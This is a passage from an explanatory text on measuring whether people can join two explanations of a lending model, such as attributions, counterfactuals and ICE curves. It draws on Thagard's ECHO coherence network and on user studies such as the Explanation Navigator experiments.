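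An evaluator can still collect ratings to learn whether people will want to use a pair of explanations. It is better to collect them after the test items, so that rating an explanation doesn't change how people use it.

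## Measuring whether users can join two explanations

People can score higher with two explanations than with one and still never connect them. A loan applicant might answer some questions from an attribution and others from a counterfactual without forming one account of how the model works. Researchers discuss this problem under the term "coherence", which they use in at least four senses.

### Four senses of coherence

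Suppose the applicant with $4,000 in her account sees only the attribution's top line, "balance lowered your score most", and the counterfactual "with a balance of $14,000, the model would have approved you". The pair can be coherent in these ways:

- **No contradiction:** both statements can be true at once.
- **Shared context:** both concern the same applicant, the same model and the same feature.
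- **Fit with prior beliefs:** she already expects banks to reward savings.
- **Correct joint understanding:** she can combine the statements and draws only conclusions that are true of the model.

The two statements are consistent, share a context and fit what she expects. She may still wrongly conclude that the bank looks only at balances, and neither statement tells her that an income of $62,000 would also have been enough.

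The terms vary between authors. *A Brief Summary of Explanatory Virtues* (2024) uses "internal consistency" for an explanation without contradictory parts and "internal coherence" for one without facts added just to fit a particular outcome. In their 2025 framework, Xuan and colleagues mean shared context, with shared information as a proxy. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review of social science research, lists coherence with prior beliefs among the main criteria people use to judge explanations. Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, argue for defining understanding by what people can do, which suits the fourth sense best.

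Each common measure addresses at most one of the four:

| Measure | What it addresses | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Number of contradictions | No contradiction | Two wrong explanations can agree |
| Shared features | Shared context | Explanations can name the same feature and give opposite advice |
| Agreement with experts | Fit with the experts' prior beliefs | Experts may know about lending but not about the model |
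| Questions that require both explanations | Correct joint understanding | People may guess the answer from common sense |
| Ratings | The user's impression of having understood | A false account can feel clear |
| Mental-effort scales | The cost of joining the explanations | Ignoring one of them takes little effort |

Expert agreement is the easiest measure to misuse. The applicant's ICE curve for balance describes the model correctly, but experienced loan officers would probably reject it because it falls at high balances.

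The number of contradictions also depends on how broadly each statement applies. *Axiomatic Characterisations of Sample-based Explainers* (2024) studies methods that explain a decision by a set of feature values. Such a method might explain one person's rejection by "balance under $14,000" and another person's approval by "income over $62,000". Someone with a balance of $4,000 and an income of $70,000 fits both, so the two explanations can't both be general rules. The paper proves that a method can't rule out all such conflicts if it also explains every case and leaves out every unnecessary condition. Short explanations may therefore conflict when people read them as general rules, but not as statements about individual applicants. An evaluator should count only the conflicts that remain when each statement is applied within its scope.

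### What a formal coherence score would need

The best-known formal theory of coherence comes from the philosopher Paul Thagard. Thagard (1997), in *Probabilistic Networks and Explanatory Coherence*, gives seven principles for deciding which propositions to accept:

1. **Symmetry:** if P coheres with Q, then Q coheres with P.
2. **Explanation:** a hypothesis coheres with what it explains and with any hypotheses that help explain it. The more hypotheses an explanation needs, the weaker these links are.
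3. **Analogy:** similar hypotheses that explain similar facts cohere.
4. **Data priority:** observations have some acceptability of their own.
5. **Contradiction:** contradictory propositions "incohere", meaning that they resist holding together.
6. **Competition:** two hypotheses that explain the same fact also incohere, unless something connects them.
7. **Acceptability:** whether to accept a proposition depends on its coherence with all the others, and a hypothesis that leaves much of the relevant evidence unexplained becomes less acceptable.

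Thagard's program ECHO turns these principles into a network. Every proposition has an activation a between −1 (rejected) and 1 (accepted). Coherent propositions have a positive link, with a default weight of 0.04, and incoherent ones have a negative link of −0.06. A special unit with a fixed activation of 1 supports the observations. At each step, the program adds up the activations of a proposition's neighbours, multiplied by the link weights w:

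net = Σ wᵢaᵢ

It then updates the proposition's own activation, which otherwise decays by 5% per step:

new a = 0.95a + net × (1 − a) if net is positive

new a = 0.95a + net × (a + 1) if net is zero or negative

The program repeats this until the activations settle.

To apply ECHO to the applicant's two explanations, an evaluator could enter the attribution's top line and the counterfactual as observations. One possible account of them is the single hypothesis that the model looks only at balance. The true account needs two hypotheses, namely that the model uses several features, including income, and that balance is the applicant's weakest. Because it takes two hypotheses to do the same work, their positive links have half the usual weight. The two accounts compete, so there are negative links between them. The middle column shows where the activations settle:

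| Hypothesis | With the two explanations | With the income counterfactual added |
|---|---|---|
| The model looks only at balance (false) | 0.61 | −0.61 |
| The model uses several features, including income (true) | −0.31 | 0.65 |
| Balance is her weakest feature (true) | −0.31 | 0.57 |

With the original pair, ECHO accepts the false account because it is simpler and nothing contradicts it. The result reverses when the evaluator adds a third observation, that the model would also have approved her with an income of $62,000. A coherence score therefore measures how well an account fits the evidence in the network, and two explanations are very little evidence about a complex model.

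People seem to have the same preference for simple accounts. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* describes an experiment by Read and Marcus-Newhall, who gave participants stories containing several events to explain. Participants preferred one cause, such as a pregnancy, to a combination of three. ECHO may therefore be a reasonable guide to what an applicant will believe after reading two explanations, though not necessarily to what she should believe.

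The competition principle causes a different problem, because rivalry is a poor default for explanations of a model, where several counterfactuals are often true at once. "Your balance was under $14,000" and "your income was under $62,000" are both true explanations of the rejection, since changing either would have reversed it. ECHO would treat them as rivals unless the evaluator enters a connection between them. Thagard recognises that many events have several causes, and gives the example of a patient who may have more than one disease. But he notes that scientists usually treat a meteorite and a fall in sea level as rival explanations for the extinction of the dinosaurs, although both could be true.

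The evaluator also has to write down every proposition, decide what explains what, and choose the weights. Language models might do some of this work, and *Benchmarking graph construction by large language models for coherence-driven inference* (2025) tests them on building such networks. But automation wouldn't supply missing evidence.

Philosophers have a related dispute about whether agreement makes claims more likely to be true. Poston (2021), in *Explanatory coherence and the impossibility of confirmation by coherence*, describes proofs that, under certain conditions, coherence cannot raise the probability of a claim. For example, if two witnesses each guess the result of a coin toss, they agree half the time, but their agreement is no evidence of how the coin landed. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentism in Epistemology*, a more modest view is that coherence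 can strengthen beliefs that already have some independent justification. For explanations, this means checking each against the model before treating their agreement as support. The evaluator can enter the results, such as the model's decisions on edited forms, as observations, so that a false account has more chances to fail.

### Clear explanations and unsupported conclusions

Users may already misunderstand the model when they see the second explanation. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan and colleagues found that people could misread even explanations they understood easily, such as feature-importance charts, and tended to be overconfident when they did.

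This makes the usual checks unreliable. A chart will do well if an evaluator asks people only what it shows or how clear it was. The mistake appears only when the evaluator asks about something the chart leaves open and offers "cannot tell" as an answer.

### Nine interviews with three explanations side by side

For *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan and colleagues interviewed nine people without training in machine learning for 70 to 90 minutes each. The participants first saw an attribution, a counterfactual and a set of ICE curves one at a time, and answered the four questions about ranking, effect, direction and action for each. They read the explicit content well but rarely recognised when an explanation couldn't answer a question. Seven of the nine assumed that the features in the counterfactual were the most important ones. Four thought a feature's share in the attribution indicated which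 way to change it.

The researchers then showed all three explanations together on a dashboard, which contained the information needed for every question. Participants still had trouble using it, for three reasons:

- **Anchoring:** they often chose one explanation that they found intuitive and used it for several different questions.
- **False confirmation:** one participant had inferred a ranking from the ICE curves, saw a similar ranking in the attribution, and took this as proof that the curves show importance. Another decided from a curve that a feature had raised the score, and thought that its absence from the counterfactual confirmed this.
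- **Ignored conflicts:** one participant couldn't make sense of the increases and decreases in the attribution, and relied on the ICE curves alone.

The false confirmations are the most worrying for anyone who measures coherence. To the participant, the explanations agreed and the attribution supported the ranking, so the participant would have rated their coherence highly. But the participant had learned a false rule about ICE curves that could fail for the next applicant.

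A chatbot that answered questions by supplying a suitable explanation didn't reliably help either. After reading an attribution, one participant still believed that the counterfactual's features were the important ones. Another was confused because the model's overall ranking of feature importance differed from the ranking for the single applicant. The chatbot's answers didn't explain why both rankings could be correct.

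The interviews are good evidence that these mistakes occur, but not of how common they are. All participants had committed to answers before seeing the dashboard, which may have made them reluctant to change their minds. People who see both explanations together from the start might anchor less.

Users can also make mistakes when they combine explanations of the same type. All nine participants assumed they could add the effects from several ICE curves. The researchers count this as a valid way to find an action, but it gives the wrong score whenever the features interact, as balance and income may for the loan applicant.

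### Disclosing the scope of the first explanation

In response, Xuan and colleagues designed a chatbot called the Explanation Navigator. It identifies what a user's question is about and checks whether the current explanation can answer it. If not, it states why and presents a second explanation that can. The idea comes from research on learning, which found that people give up misconceptions more readily when a text identifies the mistake, explains it and supplies the right answer.

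To test it, the researchers randomly divided 316 people into three conditions, for each of two first explanations:

1. The first explanation with a short note on what it shows.
2. The same, with a chatbot that only discloses the explanation's scope.
3. The same, with the full Navigator, which discloses the scope and adds a second explanation.

Participants studied two credit applicants, and those with a chatbot had to ask it at least five questions about each. Then, without the chatbot, everyone saw the first type of explanation for two new applicants and answered ten questions. The correct answer to six of them was "cannot tell from this explanation".

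| Outcome | First explanation only | With scope disclosure | With disclosure and a second explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution: recognised unanswerable questions | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| ICE curves: recognised unanswerable questions | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |
| Attribution: answered answerable questions correctly | 67.6% | 79.2% | 80.4% |
| Average time, both types (minutes) | 10.1 | 15.7 | 16.2 |

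Every increase in the first two rows is statistically significant. The third row matters because someone could recognise every unanswerable question by always answering "cannot tell", but would then get all the answerable ones wrong. People with the chatbots also improved on the answerable questions, so they hadn't merely become more cautious.

The paper's figures for overall accuracy are less reliable. For the attribution, it reports 49.3% with only the first explanation and 76.0% with the Navigator, but weighting its separate scores for the four answerable and six unanswerable questions gives about 44% and 72%. The gain is almost the same either way.

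An evaluator who chose displays by users' ratings might have rejected the one that corrected people's mistakes. People with the Navigator did not rate the explanations as significantly easier to understand. People with scope disclosure understood the attribution better than people without it, but rated it as less detailed, probably because they had become aware of what was missing.

### What the online study leaves open

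The study can't show whether a second explanation helps people only if they also learn the limits of the first, because no group received the second explanation without being told those limits. Xuan and colleagues left that group out because the interviews had already suggested that this approach wouldn't work.

If the missing group had recognised 30% of the unanswerable questions about the attribution, the second explanation would add about 1 point without disclosure and 16 points with it, so disclosure would be essential. If the group had scored 65%, disclosure would add almost nothing for people who had the second explanation. The published results are compatible with both scores. They also don't show whether a second explanation works better than a statement of limits, which Xuan and colleagues had planned to test.

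Unlike the disclosure chatbot, the Navigator gave users a second explanation and also told them why it suited their question, which gave them extra information about scope. Each participant asked the Navigator roughly 12 questions, and the reported rates suggest that each received around six complementary explanations. Their advantage could come from the content of those explanations, the repeated comparisons, or the extra guidance.

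Time differences mainly affect the comparison with the first group, which finished more than five minutes sooner. The two chatbot groups' total times differed by only half a minute, so time is unlikely to explain the Navigator's lead over disclosure alone.

A more basic limitation is that the test didn't require participants to join two explanations. They saw only one during the test, and most of the score depended on knowing what that explanation couldn't show. Knowing this helps people avoid bad combinations, but someone could know it and still be unable to make a good one.

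#### Groups and questions that would test joining

The missing comparison needs four groups, which receive either one or two explanations, with or without scope disclosure. Every group should have the same time and ask the same number of questions. The group with one explanation and no disclosure could use a chatbot that only defines terms. A fifth group could receive both explanations and the disclosure, but not the guidance on how the explanations fit together.

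Both explanations should be visible during the test, and the questions should cover four cases. For an applicant with $40,000 in her account, whose first explanation is an attribution and whose second is a set of ICE curves, they might be:

| Answerable from | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution only | Which feature lowered her score most? | Balance |
| ICE curves only | Would a slightly lower balance raise or lower her score? | Raise it |
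| Both together | Should she raise or lower the feature that hurt her score most? | Lower it |
| Neither | Is that feature the most important one for all applicants? | Cannot tell |

Her balance is unusually high on purpose. Most people would expect more savings to help, so someone relying on common sense would get the joint question wrong. If the same question were about the applicant who has $4,000, they could get it right by guessing.

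If people fail the joint question, the questions about the separate parts can show why. Suppose 60 of 100 people answer both parts correctly, and 42 of those 60 also answer the joint question correctly. That is 70%, but with two options, people who guess are right half the time. The corrected share is

(0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40

so about 40% of the people who understood both explanations could join them. The main comparison between groups should still include everyone, because the display also affects who gets the separate parts right.

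The interviews suggest also asking users whether the two explanations conflict. For some of these questions, the evaluator could replace the second explanation with one from a different model. Other questions should use pairs that only appear to conflict, like the SHAP plot that rises with age and the ICE curve that falls for the same patient. A user who can join explanations should notice the real conflicts and explain the apparent ones.

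### Integration helped with knowing how

*Bridging the Dual Nature* (Terfloth, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) tested integration directly, though with a board game instead of an AI model. Trained explainers described the game Quarto! to 104 students who didn't know it. Players place pieces with four properties, such as being tall or short, and try to complete a line of four that share a property. Each player chooses the piece that the opponent must place.

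One group of students heard mostly about how the game works, including its pieces and rules. Another heard mostly about what these are for, including goals and tactics. The integrated group heard about both about equally, and the explainers explicitly connected the two, for example by pointing out how a rule makes a tactic possible.

The researchers measured two kinds of understanding from *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations* (2023). "Knowing that" is knowledge of facts about the game, which they tested with statements to accept or reject. "Knowing how" is the ability to use those facts, which they tested by showing game positions and asking for the right choice.

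The integrated group scored a little under half a standard deviation higher on "knowing how" than the other two groups combined (p = 0.030). It did no better on "knowing that" (p = 0.349), although Terfloth and colleagues had predicted a benefit for both. They suggest that students can learn facts from either kind of explanation, but need to connect the two to choose a good move.

If that is right, an evaluator who only tests whether users remember what two explanations contain could miss the benefit of joining them. The evidence is fragile, however:

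- When the researchers compared the three groups separately, the difference in knowing how was not significant (p = 0.087).
- They excluded two students who had failed an attention check. With those two included, even the combined comparison was not significant (p = 0.111).
- The test of knowing how had only six items, which did not measure one ability very consistently (Cronbach's α, a measure of how well items agree, was 0.49).
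- Many students got nearly all of the factual questions right, which left little room for integration to improve their scores.

Differences in length may explain part of the integrated group's advantage. The explanations averaged 4.4 minutes for how the game works, 8.6 minutes for what it is for, and 7.6 minutes for the integrated version. The integrated group did better than the group with the 8.6-minute explanation, which is evidence that time was not the whole reason. But judging by the proportions of each kind of content, the integrated group heard about as much on how the game works as the group that heard only that, plus several minutes on tactics. No group heard the same mixture without the connecting statements, so the benefit may have come from having both kinds of content rather than from connecting them.

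The researchers also checked whether students understood more when the explainer switched between the two topics more often, or when an integrated explanation began with more about how the game works. Neither made a detectable difference. Only 33 students received integrated explanations, so the second check could have missed a moderate effect.

### Order and mental effort

Another experiment, reported in *Learning from How Users Interpret* (Munduku and Negre, 2026), found that the order of sentences in an explanation had a large effect. The 122 participants received recommendations for a film, an exhibition, a workshop and a concert, each with a six-sentence explanation in which only the order of the sentences varied. Beforehand, participants had written about four other situations, and a program used these texts to estimate which kinds of information each person emphasised. The explanation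 then followed the person's own pattern of emphasis, another participant's, the average, or an order that a language model chose after seeing the person's pattern and the sentences.

For each recommendation, one question asked for a fact and another required participants to combine at least two pieces of information:

| Order based on | Factual questions | Combining questions | Reported a lot of mental effort |
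|---|---|---|---|
| The person's own pattern | 89.3% | 83.6% | 23.0% |
| Another participant's pattern | 72.1% | 59.8% | 36.1% |
| The average pattern | 68.9% | 59.0% | 36.1% |
| A language model's choice | 81.1% | 64.8% | 36.1% |

Participants were more accurate overall with their own order than with each of the others (p < 0.001). The gain looks larger for combining questions than for the other kind, but the difference was not significant. Participants answered after the explanation had disappeared, so better memory may explain part of the effect.

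An effect this large from rearranging six sentences is surprising and needs replication. If it holds for explanations of models, a pair that fails in one order might succeed in another. Showing each order to half of the participants would remove the bias from the average, but the average could still hide people who do well with only one order. The evaluator should report the results for each order as well as the average.

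The differences in mental effort could be due to chance (p = 0.18 after correction for multiple tests). Munduku and Negre measured effort with a single question with three possible answers, a measure that would detect only fairly large effects. Xuan and colleagues expected that shared information makes explanations easier to combine, but this also remains untested.

Even a precise effort scale would be ambiguous without a test of whether users can join the two explanations. The interview participant who ignored the attribution had less to work out than someone who tried to reconcile it with the ICE curves. In *EXMOS*, the hybrid dashboard had both the highest workload and the best task results. Effort ratings are most useful when two displays lead to about the same accuracy on joint questions. The display that takes less effort is then better, at least if users have read both explanations.
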